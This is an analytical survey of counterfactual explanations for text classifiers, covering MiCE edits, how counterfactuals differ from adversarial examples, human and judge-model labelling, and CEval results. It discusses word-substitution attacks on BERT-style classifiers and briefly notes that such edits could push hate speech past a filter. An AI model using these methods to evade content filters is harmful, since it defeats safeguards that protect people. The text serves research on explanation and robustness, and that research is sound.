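Ross and colleagues give an example from RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. In one story, Mark goes up in George's small plane, is badly frightened, and thanks George for "those two trips", meaning his first and his last. The question is how often Mark went up in the plane, and the classifier predicted "twice" instead of "only once". After MiCE changed "trips" to "tricks", the classifier predicted the correct answer.

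The correct answer was "only once" before and after the edit. As with E1, only the prediction changed, but this time the edit removed an error instead of causing one. The change points the developer to the joke as the source of the error. Ross and colleagues suggest checking next whether the classifier has trouble with non-literal language in general.

When there are more than two labels, the prediction and the true label can both change and still differ. In the jelly-bean problem from the study by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the edit changed the correct answer to 22 and the model's answer to 26. Evaluators therefore need to compare the new prediction with the new true label, as well as each with its old value.

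### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The dispute over edits like E1 began with images. Wachter and colleagues noticed that attacks on image classifiers already searched for the smallest change that alters the label, and they called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". But they noted that the attacks tended to change many pixels slightly, whereas a useful explanation changes a few variables, and that the altered images did not seem to come from a possible world.

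Browne and Swift reject both differences. Other researchers have fooled image classifiers by altering a single pixel, so an adversarial example can also change few variables, and it still doesn't give a useful explanation. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since some still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a poor camera. Browne and Swift hold that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent because both solve the same optimisation problem. In their view, the difference is whether the thing that changes means something to the person who receives the explanation, as an income does and the redness of one pixel doesn't.

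This criterion would probably make E1 an explanation. Browne and Swift count individual letters as raw data, like pixels, but anyone can understand that the review would have been classified as positive with "movie" instead of "film". The reason can be silly and still count. They say that a counterfactual naming race, gender or age as the deciding factor in a hiring decision still explains the decision, even if it only gives people grounds to disregard that decision.

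Freiesleben doubts that meaning separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because attackers can change meaningful variables too. In his example, a loan applicant claims to have two more pets than she has, and the model grants the loan. The number of pets is easy to understand, but her actual circumstances haven't changed. Other researchers have designed attacks on tabular data that change features experts consider irrelevant.

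#### The perfect classifier

Freiesleben argues that the essential difference is the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, or else it would be no use as an attack. If $y_{\text{true}}(x')$ is the true label of the edited input, this adds a condition to the change of prediction:

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y_{\text{true}}(x').$$

A counterfactual only has to satisfy the first part. Its prediction may be right or wrong. (He regards his stricter standard of closeness for counterfactuals as a minor difference.)

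He supports this with a thought experiment about an image classifier that is right about every image that has a true label. Starting from a handwritten 3, a search for the nearest image with a different prediction might find a 9 that looks much like that 3. The 9 is a counterfactual, but it can't be an adversarial example, because the classifier is right about it. So counterfactuals and adversarial examples can't be the same thing.

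The argument works against the claim that the two are identical, but it leaves the claim about the search intact. Suppose that a model computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ from numerical features and predicts one label above 0 and the other below. The shortest step to the decision boundary is

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} \, w.$$

With weights of (3, 4) and a score of −5, the step is (0.6, 0.8). *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) shows that for models of this kind, with suitable settings, the method of Wachter and colleagues gives the same solution as DeepFool, a well-known attack. The formula doesn't include the true label, so the calculation doesn't show whether the new prediction is wrong. The result doesn't carry over directly to text, where no such step exists between two words, but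 MiCE's search doesn't use the true label of the edited text either.

Browne and Swift are inconsistent on this point. Their formula for adversarial examples only requires the prediction to change, but their verbal description is of inputs that the network misclassifies. The nearest 9 in the thought experiment satisfies the formula but doesn't fit the description. It seems best to say that one search can produce both kinds of result, and that the true label of the edited input determines which kind it has produced.

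Some edited texts fit neither description because they have no true label. Freiesleben allows for this when an input is unrealistic or experts disagree about it. For example, readers might be unable to say whether a classifier was wrong to label a sentence about a "far too masterpiece" film positive. So even his perfect classifier could have a nearest counterfactual that is gibberish.

#### Two definitions for text

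In their survey of explanation methods, Madsen and colleagues say that a counterfactual should have a different true label from the original text, while an adversarial example should have the same one. They cite the MiCE paper by Ross and colleagues for this distinction, but Ross and colleagues only require the prediction to change to the target label. They do describe adversarial examples as edits that leave the true label unchanged, but say that their own edits can either change it or keep it, and that the classifier may be right or wrong about them.

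When there are only two labels and the classifier got the original right, the survey's distinction and Freiesleben's give the same result for every edit that flips the prediction. They give different results when the classifier got the original wrong. MiCE's edit to Mark's joke left the correct answer unchanged, so it is an adversarial example by the survey's rule, even though the classifier answers the edited question correctly. Freiesleben would not call it one, which seems right because a correct answer doesn't help an attacker.

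Ross and colleagues also say that current methods for generating adversarial examples cannot produce their kind of edit, because those methods can rely on paraphrases and other changes that preserve meaning. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, because E1 satisfies it and a search restricted to paraphrases could find E1. A more plausible claim is that such a search would miss some edits of their kind, such as E3.

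The disagreement with the survey is partly about terminology. Madsen and colleagues list adversarial examples as a separate type of explanation, one that shows what would break a model's prediction. They even suggest that it might be more interesting to discover that changing a women's chess club to a men's flips a label than to find another pair of synonyms that does. If the classifier screens job applications, the flip matters because that edit shouldn't change the true label. Madsen and colleagues also acknowledge that it can be hard to require an opposite true label, which doesn't depend on the model, while using the model's behaviour to guide the search.

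### Whether an error makes an explanation worse

E1 shows what a counterfactual is supposed to show, which is a change that is enough to flip the prediction. The change here is a single synonym, and the reader also learns that the classifier gets the edited text wrong.

Requiring the true label to change could produce worse explanations. For a classifier that uses only ratings, the smallest edit that flips the prediction changes only the rating, as E2 does. If readers judge that E2 is still negative, an evaluator who requires a new true label has to reject it in favor of something like E3, which also rewrites the complaint. The extra changes would mislead readers, as the unnecessary change of gender does in Freiesleben's loan example.

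Requiring the true label to change along with the prediction would make classifiers look better than they are. Suppose a generator flips the prediction on 100 correctly labelled reviews, and 40 of these edits leave the true label unchanged. The classifier is wrong about those 40, so discarding them leaves only the 60 edits it gets right. Freiesleben notes that people specifically want the discarded kind of edit for contesting an unfair decision and for finding bugs.

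Ross and colleagues warn that someone could use MiCE to alter hate speech just enough to get it past a filter. If the filter's developer found the same edit first, they could use it to see what to fix.

There are still good reasons to want edits that change the true label. They are necessary for training data that carries the new label. They are also more useful to people who want advice, since an honest applicant can't improve her chances by claiming pets she doesn't have. And we may learn little from E1 about how the classifier usually works. Swapping "film" for "movie" might flip the prediction for this review alone, whereas replacing criticism with praise would probably flip it for many reviews.

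This last concern applies to any single edit, whether or not the true label changes. To find out whether a change matters beyond one text, researchers have to look for it across many edits.

### Star ratings in film reviews

Ross and colleagues did this after noticing edits like the change from 7/10 to 4/10 in the glowing war-film review. They took MiCE's edits of 5,000 test reviews and kept the 902 whose edit distance was at most 5% of the original's length. For each token, they compared how often MiCE removed or inserted it with how often it occurred in the original reviews. These five tokens had the highest ratios in each group:

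| | Target label "positive" | Target label "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable |
| Inserted | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Nine of the 20 entries are numbers, and all nine fit the pattern of replacing low ratings with high ones or the reverse. Ross and colleagues conclude that when a review contains a rating, the classifier may ignore the rest of the text.

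The analysis makes it unlikely that the war-film review was an isolated case, but it doesn't show how often the classifier relies on ratings. The 902 edits are less than a fifth of the total, and Ross and colleagues chose small edits because they were looking for simple shortcuts. A high ratio means only that MiCE edited a token more often than the token's frequency would suggest, which could still be rarely. A more direct test would be to change only the rating in every review that contains one and count the flips.

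#### Two answers to what the true label is

Whether the classifier is wrong about the war-film review depends on how the reviews were labelled. Ross and colleagues used IMDB reviews from Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which has 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. A review is labelled negative if the reviewer gave the film 4 out of 10 or lower, and positive if the score was 7 or higher. The labelled data excludes reviews with scores in between.

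MiCE's edit therefore changed the review's score from the lowest positive one to the highest negative one. The true label changed along with the prediction under the dataset's rule, so the classifier is right about the edited review. Most readers would probably still call the review positive, since everything except its last four characters is favourable, and by that standard only the prediction changed and the classifier is wrong.

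The rule uses the reviewer's score, but no reviewer scored the edited text, so applying the rule means assuming that the rating in the text matches the score. The assumption is reasonable for most real reviews, where the same person chose both. It is less certain for a review that praises everything about a film and then gives it 4/10, because a real reviewer who wrote that might have mistyped the number.

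The classifier labelled 95.9% of the test reviews correctly, but testing its accuracy couldn't have shown that it relies on ratings. The test labels follow the same rule as the training labels, so a classifier that uses ratings in the text will do well on both. Ross and colleagues call this reliance an artifact of the dataset, which makes sense if the classifier is supposed to judge what a review says. If it is supposed to predict the reviewer's score, however, a rating in the text is the best evidence available.

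The same question applies to E2. Under the dataset's rule, its 9/10 rating makes it positive, so three of the five edits in the worked example (E2, E3 and E5) change the true label, and the true-label change rate is 60%. If readers decide that the complaint about length outweighs the rating, only E3 and E5 change it, and the rate falls to 40% with the same edits and classifier.

The two standards also differ on which texts have a true label. A review rated 5/10 has none under the dataset's rule, although readers could still judge whether it is favourable. Conversely, E4 is negative under the rule because of its 4/10, even if readers can't make sense of the sentence.

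For some decisions, neither standard is available. Browne and Swift argue that a predicted house price can be compared with the actual price, but a model that decides who gets a loan creates the outcome itself, so there is no independent truth to check against. This is slightly overstated, because a bank can see whether the people it accepted repay. It can't see whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and they are the people most likely to ask for a counterfactual. An evaluator can establish that an edit to a rejected application flips the decision, but may be unable to find out whether the new decision is right.

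## How a change of the true label is measured

To find out whether an edit has changed the true label, evaluators usually have to ask readers. The dataset's labelling rule seldom helps, since no reviewer has scored the edited text. Below, "true label" means the label readers would give, except in references to the dataset's label.

### Asking annotators

Annotators read each edited text and choose its label from the dataset's list. They should not see the target label, because someone who knows that an edit was meant to make a review positive may look for reasons to call it positive. Mixing in unedited texts also helps, because annotators then can't assume that every text was edited.

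Annotators also disagree with the dataset's labels on unedited texts. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people label short reviews as positive or negative. Each participant saw five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, and never two versions of the same one. For the unaltered reviews, their labels matched the dataset's 88.78% of the time. An evaluator who compares people's labels for edited texts with the dataset's labels for the originals would therefore count about 11% of labels as changed even if the edits had no effect. Having people label the originals too avoids most of this problem.

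Alternatively, annotators can see both versions and say whether the label should be the same. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) did this in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* for edits meant to preserve the true label. To test whether a classifier for toxic comments reacts to the mere mention of a group, they had a language model remove the mention from comments, with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". A change in the classifier's prediction is an error only if the true label stayed the same. Showing both versions makes the comparison explicit, but it also draws attention to the changed words and often reveals the purpose of the edit.

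At least two people should label each text so that evaluators can measure agreement. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts to which both annotators gave the same label, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two annotators agree on 80% of reviews and each calls half of them positive, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. A low kappa can come from careless annotators or from texts without a clear label. If the same annotators agree well on the unedited texts, the more likely cause is that the edited texts lack a clear label.

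#### Texts without a clear label

Annotators also need a "can't tell" option. If they have to label E4's "far too masterpiece" positive or negative, some will guess, and about half of those guesses will look like a changed label.

The true-label change rate can depend heavily on how evaluators count unclear texts. Suppose that out of 100 edited texts, 60 have a new true label, 25 have the old one and 15 are unclear. The rate is 60% if evaluators count the unclear texts as unchanged, 71% if they leave them out and 75% if they count them as changed. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate whichever rate they prefer.

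The cautious way to treat "unsure" ratings depends on the study's purpose. Fryer and colleagues took a majority vote, discarded ties, and counted a majority for "unsure" as a judgement that the label was not the same. This was cautious because they needed edits that preserve the label. In a study of edits meant to change the label, the same rule would count every text with an "unsure" majority as a success.

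Discarding texts can also inflate the measured rate of label change. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, projects that collect human-written counterfactuals often have several annotators check each edit and remove those with low agreement. This improves a training set, but a rate computed afterwards describes only the edits that were kept.

### Two rates and a shared name

If $y_{\text{true}}(x)$ is the true label of a text $x$, the true-label change rate is

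$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ y_{\text{true}}(x'_i) \neq y_{\text{true}}(x_i) \right].$$

This rate does not involve the explained model. To connect the two, evaluators can compute the share of prediction flips in which the true label also changed:

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[ f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i) \text{ and } y_{\text{true}}(x'_i) \neq y_{\text{true}}(x_i) \right]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[ f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i) \right]}.$$

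In the worked example, four edits flip the prediction. Two of them, E3 and E5, also change the true label, and E2 arguably does too. The share of flips that change the true label is therefore 2/4, or 3/4 if E2 is counted.

This share is more useful than the flip rate to someone who makes training data. If they keep every edit that flips the classifier and label it "positive", one or two of the four examples they keep will have the wrong label. A low share is not a defect when the edits are used as explanations.

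The true-label change rate is easy to confuse with the flip rate because the two can have nearly the same name. *iFlip* calls the flip rate the "label flipping rate", while the "label flip rate" in *Truth or Twist?* (2025), a study of judge models by some of the same researchers, is meant to count changes in the true label. Readers who see either name need to check which label the rate refers to and who or what assigned it.

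### Human checks of word-substitution attacks

An attack fails if it changes the true label along with the prediction, although an automatic evaluation may count it as a success. When people check attacks by hand, they therefore also measure how often replacing a few words changes the true label by accident.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine published attacks on sentiment classifiers, using film and service reviews of at most 50 words. All nine replace words. Three get their replacements from a masked language model, and the others use evolutionary or greedy searches.

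| Attack | Method | Texts that people gave the dataset's label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4 |
| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4 |
| BERTAttack | masked language model | 71.1 |
| PSO | evolutionary search | 63.5 |
| FGA | evolutionary search | 84.2 |
| IGA | evolutionary search | 87.5 |
| PWWS | greedy search | 74.8 |
| TextFooler | greedy search | 85.9 |
| Kuleshov | greedy search | 86.8 |
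| All altered texts | | 71.9 |
| Unaltered texts | | 88.8 |

For FGA, IGA, TextFooler and Kuleshov, the difference from unaltered texts was not statistically significant. For BAE and CLARE, people did little better than guessing. This may be because words with opposite meanings fit the same contexts, so a masked language model can easily replace "superb" with "dreadful".

The number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether people kept the original label, so edit distance could not have replaced the human check.

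Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. This overstates what the attacks did, because people also disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of the unaltered texts. If they make such errors equally often on both kinds of text, and $T$ is the share of altered texts whose true label changed, then

$$0.2814 = T(1 - 0.1122) + (1 - T)\,0.1122,$$

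which gives $T \approx 0.22$.

The disagreement would also be about 28% if no attack had reversed a review's sentiment but 44% of the altered texts were so garbled that people guessed. Participants did rate the altered texts as less clear, giving them an average of 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for the unaltered ones. Because they had to answer "positive" or "negative", their labels don't show whether a review was reversed or unreadable.

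#### Meaning and label

In an earlier study, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people to judge whether attacks preserved a review's meaning, rather than to label it. Participants saw the original and altered reviews and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of GeneticAttack, a predecessor of FGA, averaged 2.70, both well below the researchers' standard of 4 ("agree").

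A stricter version of TextFooler accepted a replacement only if the cosine between the two words' embeddings was at least 0.9, the cosine between the two texts' embeddings was at least 0.98, and a grammar checker found no new errors. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets, but the attack's success rate fell from between 85% and 93% to between 5% and 14%. Most of the drop came from the threshold for words. Removing that threshold raised the success rate to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it by at most about one percentage point.

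A change in meaning often leaves the true label unchanged, so it doesn't follow that most of the original attacks changed the label. TextFooler seems to damage the meaning much more often than it changes the label. One of its edits turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but hardly negative. Another turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which most readers would no longer take as praise. In the later study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people still gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the original label.

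The label can also change when the meaning does not. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. Rating how well an edit preserves meaning therefore can't replace asking whether the label changed, although it may be useful to do both.

### Judge models as labellers

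Human labels are expensive. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Kaushik and colleagues' workers took four to five minutes to write and check one counterfactual, at a cost of about $0.80. Many researchers have a judge model assign the labels instead. Many models label ordinary film reviews with over 90% accuracy, so labeling looks easier for them than judging how well a text reads, where judge models have several known biases.

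Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, tested how well this works on edits generated by two methods. FIZLE, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, has a language model list the key words of a text and then use them to edit it. FLARE has the model name the features behind the label, find the words connected to them, and change those words as little as possible. Five models generated the edits: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. The texts came from AG News (news articles on four topics), SST2 (sentences from film reviews) and SNLI.

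There were 15 judge models in total, and seven of them labelled each generator's edits:

- the generator itself
- another model from the same family
- a distilled version of the generator, which had received further training on text written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1
- BERT and RoBERTa, each fine-tuned (trained further) on the dataset in question
- Phi-4 and Mistral Large, which are unrelated to the generators and had no such fine-tuning.

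Ninety native speakers of English labelled 45 edited texts for each combination of method, generator and dataset. They chose the most suitable label from the dataset's list and could add that several labels applied. Their kappa was 0.55, which would mean that two people agreed on about 78% of the film-review sentences, 70% of the SNLI pairs and 66% of the news articles if the labels were equally common. When no label had a majority, the researchers chose one themselves. With two annotators per text, every disagreement is a tie, so the researchers may have chosen a sizeable share of the labels.

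The paper reports at least two labels per text, but its published numbers allow only one. Each participant received 15 texts, which makes 1,350 labels in total. With 45 texts for each combination of two methods, five generators and three datasets, there were also 1,350 texts to label. Either some participants labelled more than 15 texts or many texts received only one label.

#### How far the judges were from people

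The table gives the results for edits that Qwen2.5 7B made with FIZLE and then labelled itself.

| Dataset | Changed according to people (%) | Changed according to the judge (%) | People minus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80.0 | 59.6 | +20.4 |
| SST2 | 62.2 | 85.8 | −23.6 |
| SNLI | 100.0 | 55.8 | +44.2 |

The paper reports only the human rates and the differences, which it describes as the judge's rate minus the human rate. That can't be right, because the judge's rate of label changes on SNLI would then be 144.2%. The signs make sense only as the human rate minus the judge's. If the human rates are correct, the judge's rate was therefore too low on AG News and too high on SST2.

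Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared the types of judge by counting how often each type came closest to the people's rate and how often it was furthest away. Independent judges without fine-tuning were closest 2.17 times as often as they were furthest. This ratio was 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for fine-tuned ones, so the paper recommends independent judges without fine-tuning.

Even the best judge differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average, and this figure seems optimistic. Picking the closest judge separately for each of the 30 combinations gives an average difference of about 22 points, but that choice requires already having the human labels. Using Phi-4 throughout gives about 26 points.

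Some of the gap comes from the small human samples. With 45 texts and a rate of 62%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{45}} \approx 0.14,$$

or 14 points in either direction. The judges' rates in the table come from a larger set of edits than the 45 that people labelled, so a perfect judge would also have missed the people's rate by 5 or 6 points on average. That is far less than 22.

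The researchers also report how often each judge found a changed label in the same 45 texts, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference between judges. Qwen2.5 14B judged that the label had changed in 42 of its 45 FIZLE edits of film-review sentences, while people judged that it had changed in 26 of them. The model and the people therefore disagreed on at least 16 texts, or 36%. The same model scores about 93% on ordinary sentences from the same dataset, so its accuracy on those is a poor guide to how it labels edited texts.

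BERT is an even clearer example. It had the highest score of all 15 judges on ordinary news articles (95%), but on Llama 3 8B's FLARE edits it found a changed topic in 7 of 45 articles, while people found one in 39. For every generator that used FLARE, BERT's results on AG News were also further from people's than any other judge's.

Some edited news articles have no clear topic. In one FIZLE edit with the target label "business", the pitcher Randy Johnson strikes out 14 "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters" and ends his baseball team's losing streak "in the stock market". The judge, a distilled version of Llama 3 70B, labelled the text "business", although its output mentioned the confusion. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a person might answer "sports" if they recognised Johnson, or "business" if they didn't and relied on the financial words. Part of the gap between people and judges may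 therefore come from texts that should count as unclear.

Similar rates also don't show that a judge and people agree about individual texts. If each finds a change in 28 of 45 texts, they could agree on every text or disagree on as many as 34. A better comparison would measure their agreement text by text, for instance with a kappa statistic.

The formula adds another source of error because it compares the judge's label for the edited text with the dataset's label for the original. If the judge would mislabel the original, the formula can count a change where there was none. Llama 3 8B labels only about 51% of ordinary SNLI pairs correctly, so the formula would count a changed label for roughly half of them even with no edits. Running each judge on the originals as well would reveal these errors.

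#### The 100% on SNLI

People found a changed label in all 450 SNLI edits, which covered both methods and all five generators. On the same texts, the judges' rates ranged from 42% to 91%.

The human figure seems unlikely to be accurate. Even if every true label had changed, annotators with a kappa of 0.55 would probably make some mistakes. If they had only a 1% chance of wrongly giving each text its original label, the chance of no such mistakes in 450 texts would be about 1%.

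Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that inserted keywords strongly influenced the annotators, while language models weighed the whole text. If so, the human labels are a poor standard for this dataset, and the model judges may have been more accurate. The instructions may also have contributed. They described the study as a test of how people simulate a model's behaviour and called the edited texts "explanations", and participants had to base their labels solely on these texts. Some may therefore have tried to guess what a model would answer. An error in matching the label names could also produce 100% everywhere, but there is no direct evidence of one.

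The SNLI results also affect the ranking of the judges. When people report a change in 100% of cases, the closest judge is the one that reports the most changes. Mistral Large, one of the two independent judges without fine-tuning, was the furthest from people on SNLI for all five generators with FLARE, by 48 to 62 points, but it may have been the strictest judge rather than the worst. The advice about which type of judge to use is therefore less secure than the main finding, which doesn't depend on SNLI. Without that dataset, the closest judge in each combination still differs from people by about 20 points on average.

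#### Training on the judges' labels

Good labels from a judge should improve a classifier trained on them. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on 500 original texts plus FIZLE edits of those texts, using the judges' labels for the edits. On ordinary AG News articles, accuracy rose from 77% without the edits to as much as 88% with them.

The paper concludes that judges whose labels are closer to people's provide better training labels, but its results are mixed. For each of the five generators, a new classifier was most accurate on ordinary news articles when trained on labels from one of the fine-tuned judges, BERT or RoBERTa, whose labels were mostly the furthest from people's. The researchers suggest that these labels suited the classifier because its architecture is the same as, or similar to, that of the judges.

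They also tested the new classifiers on the edits that people had labelled. On AG News, judges that agreed more with people tended to give better results (a rank correlation of 0.41), but the relationship was weak on the other two datasets. Accuracy on the human-labelled news edits was 30.7% without the extra training data and lower with it, whichever judge had supplied the labels. Guessing among the four topics would give about 25%. Training on the edits therefore helped with ordinary articles but, at least by these human labels, not with edited ones.

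### Combining people and a judge

A judge can still be useful if people check a random sample of its labels. The evaluator subtracts the judge's rate of label changes on the sample from the people's rate, then adds the difference to the judge's rate on the full set. For the FIZLE edits of news articles by Qwen2.5 7B, the judge found that the true label changed in 59.6% of the full set. On the 45 texts that people labelled, the judge found changes in 62.2% and people found them in 80.0%. Adding the difference of 17.8 points to 59.6% gives a corrected rate of 77.4%.

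The correction removes the judge's average error, but the sample size still limits the precision of the result. Here, the margin of error would be about 12 points at best, which is no better than using the 45 human labels alone. The judge reduces the need for human labels only if it agrees with people on most individual texts. Without such a judge, estimating a rate near 62% to within 5 points takes about 360 human-labeled texts, or 720 labels if two people read each text.

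## When small edits and natural edits conflict

A review usually expresses its verdict in several places. The example review does so in its complaint about the film's length and in its 4/10 rating. E2 changes only the rating, so it stays close to the original, but the complaint is now followed by a 9/10. E3 also changes the complaint, which makes the review consistent but takes three changes instead of one.

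The same thing happens with real reviews. The review that calls a film "terrible" and "pure trash" also says that its writer is "still screwed up from it" 17 years later. Nguyen and colleagues point out that MiCE and another method, CREST, replaced "terrible" and "trash" but left "screwed up" in place, which made the result less cohesive. The crowd workers' version calls the film "incredible" and "pure gold" and says the writer is "still hype about it". Replacing "terrible" and "trash" takes two word edits, and changing the ending to match takes three more.

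Searching for the smallest edit that flips the prediction also tends to produce odd wording. An accurate classifier is right about most natural texts, so a natural edit that doesn't change the true label rarely flips the prediction. But training does little to control its predictions on ungrammatical text, and there are far more ungrammatical edits than natural ones. Suppose 300 of the roughly 600,000 one-word replacements in a 12-word review read naturally, and 3 of those flip the prediction. If one in a thousand of the others also flips it, there are about 600 unnatural flips and only 3 natural ones.

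If $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of natural texts, then

$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{N},\; f(x') \neq f(x)} d(x, x') \;\ge\; \min_{f(x') \neq f(x)} d(x, x'),$$

because the left side searches only some of the texts that the right side searches. Requiring natural text can therefore make the best edit longer but never shorter. Sometimes it costs nothing, as with E1, which reads naturally and changes one word. The inequality also applies only to the best possible edits. A method that makes unnecessary changes can improve on size and naturalness at the same time.

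### The CEval comparison

In CEval, Nguyen and colleagues compared four automatic methods with human editors. They used 488 film reviews that had been edited both by crowd workers for Kaushik and colleagues and by experts for Gardner and colleagues. Their classifier was a BERT model with 89% accuracy, and MiCE and GBDA had access to it while editing. Like MiCE, CREST blanks out words and has a language model fill the gaps, but it uses a separately trained model to choose which words to blank out and checks its edits with its own classifier. The human editors and Llama 2, which received one example in its prompt, worked from the text alone.

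Text quality in the table is the average of ChatGPT's scores for grammar, cohesiveness and fluency.

| Film reviews | Flip rate | Distance (tokens) | Perplexity | Text quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 1.00 | 38.5 | 62.1 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 0.97 | 46.1 | 84.1 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 0.71 | 70.5 | 44.7 | 2.27 |
| Llama 2 | 0.70 | 73.9 | 41.3 | 3.14 |
| Experts | 0.81 | 29.3 | 56.2 | 2.96 |
| Crowd workers | 0.85 | 25.0 | 52.4 | 2.93 |

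The two automatic methods with the smaller edits have the higher perplexities, which suggests a trade-off between edit size and naturalness. However, CREST has a low perplexity but the worst text quality of all. Only Llama 2 makes large edits and scores well on both perplexity and text quality.

The distances also cover only the edits that flipped the prediction. Over all edits, Llama 2's average falls from 73.9 to 59.2 tokens, which implies that its failed edits averaged about 25 tokens and seem to have failed mostly because they changed too little. GBDA's average rises from 46.1 to 64.2. Failed edits can't explain this rise, because the 3% that failed would have to average about 650 tokens. The two averages probably differ in some other way, so it is uncertain whether GBDA or Llama 2 has the smaller distance.

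On SNLI, where the classifier was 90% accurate, the results were less tidy:

| SNLI | Flip rate | Distance (tokens) | Perplexity | Text quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 0.85 | 5.64 | 160 | 3.33 |
| GBDA | 0.94 | 4.85 | 143 | 2.16 |
| CREST | 0.39 | 3.53 | 60.9 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2 | 0.39 | 6.15 | 57.0 | 3.63 |
| Crowd workers | 0.75 | 4.06 | 72.1 | 3.58 |

GBDA's text has slightly better perplexity than MiCE's, but ChatGPT rated it more than a point lower. Whether a method sacrifices naturalness can therefore depend on how the evaluator measures naturalness.

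Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything. Methods built for counterfactuals flip labels well but write worse than a prompted language model. Part of this result reflects the age of the model they prompted, Llama 2. Wang and colleagues, who developed *iFlip*, tested Llama 3.3 70B with the same BERT classifier for film reviews. Its single attempts flipped 92% of the classifier's predictions, with a perplexity of 35. On SNLI, however, its single attempts flipped only 40% to 53%, not much more than Llama 2's 39%. These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different prompts and samples.

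### Why human edits flip fewer predictions

The human editors tried to change the true label and never saw the classifier's predictions. If they succeeded, then whenever the prediction doesn't flip, the classifier is wrong about the original or the edited text. Nguyen and colleagues would expect human edits to flip every prediction and take the shortfall as a sign of the classifier's limitations.

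With ordinary error rates, though, nobody should expect 100%. Suppose the classifier is right about a share $a$ of the originals and a share $b$ of the edited texts, and that its errors are independent. With two labels, and a true label that always changes, the prediction flips when the classifier is right both times or wrong both times:

$$F = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

If the classifier is 89% accurate on both the original and the edited film reviews, the expected flip rate is about 80%. The observed rates were slightly higher, at 81% for the experts' edits and 85% for the crowd workers', so there is no sign that the edited reviews were unusually hard for this classifier.

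On SNLI, by contrast, which has three labels, a classifier with 90% accuracy on both versions and errors spread evenly over the wrong labels would have an expected flip rate of about 91%. The crowd workers' edits had a flip rate of only 75%, which suggests that the classifier had more trouble with these edits than with ordinary pairs.

Nguyen and colleagues also show a film review for which most editors failed to flip the classifier's prediction. The reviewer accuses the film of misusing quantum mechanics "to justify nonsensical ideas". A crowd worker changed "nonsensical" to "wise" and added a sentence recommending the film to everyone, but the classifier still predicted "negative". The edited review still contains a complaint about "postmodernistic nonsense", so even a person might be unsure how to label it.

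Only MiCE and GBDA flipped this prediction. Both methods have high flip rates, but they achieved this flip by producing text that no reviewer would write. MiCE's version begins "This excellent film has nothing more to say than to condemn quantum mechanics". GBDA made dozens of changes, one of which turned "well-founded and stupid" ideas into "well-beautiful and beautiful" ones.

### Evidence that both can improve

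The crowd workers' edits to film reviews were the smallest in CEval, and they scored better than MiCE's on perplexity and text quality. This suggests that MiCE could have made smaller and more natural edits. But the crowd workers' average distance covers only the 85% of reviews on which their edits flipped the prediction, while MiCE's covers all the reviews, including any that needed larger changes.

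Ross and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing MiCE's edits with human edits on 76 film reviews where both flipped the prediction. The human edits were slightly smaller (14.9% of the words against 17.9%), and their fluency ratio was slightly closer to the ideal of 1.0 (1.01 against 0.949).

MiCE reached these similar scores mostly by changing different words, with only about 30% overlap. CEval shows this less directly. If two edits of a review have nothing in common, the distance between them is roughly the sum of their distances from the original. For MiCE and the crowd workers, this sum is 63.1 tokens and the measured distance is 55.5, so shared changes reduced the distance by less than 8 tokens. For Llama 2 and the crowd workers, the reduction was about 14 tokens.

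Nguyen and colleagues consider MiCE the most promising substitute for human editors because its edits are the closest to human edits. But MiCE's edits are close mainly because they are small. Llama 2's edits overlapped more with the crowd workers' edits, perhaps partly because larger edits have more chances to overlap.

#### Training a better editor

Ross and colleagues also found that training MiCE's language model, T5, before editing made the edits both smaller and more fluent. In this training, T5 learns to fill in blanked-out words given the rest of the text and a label. During editing, MiCE searches for the smallest share of words, up to 55%, that it can blank out and still get the target label. It can blank out fewer words if T5 fills the gaps with words that suit that label.

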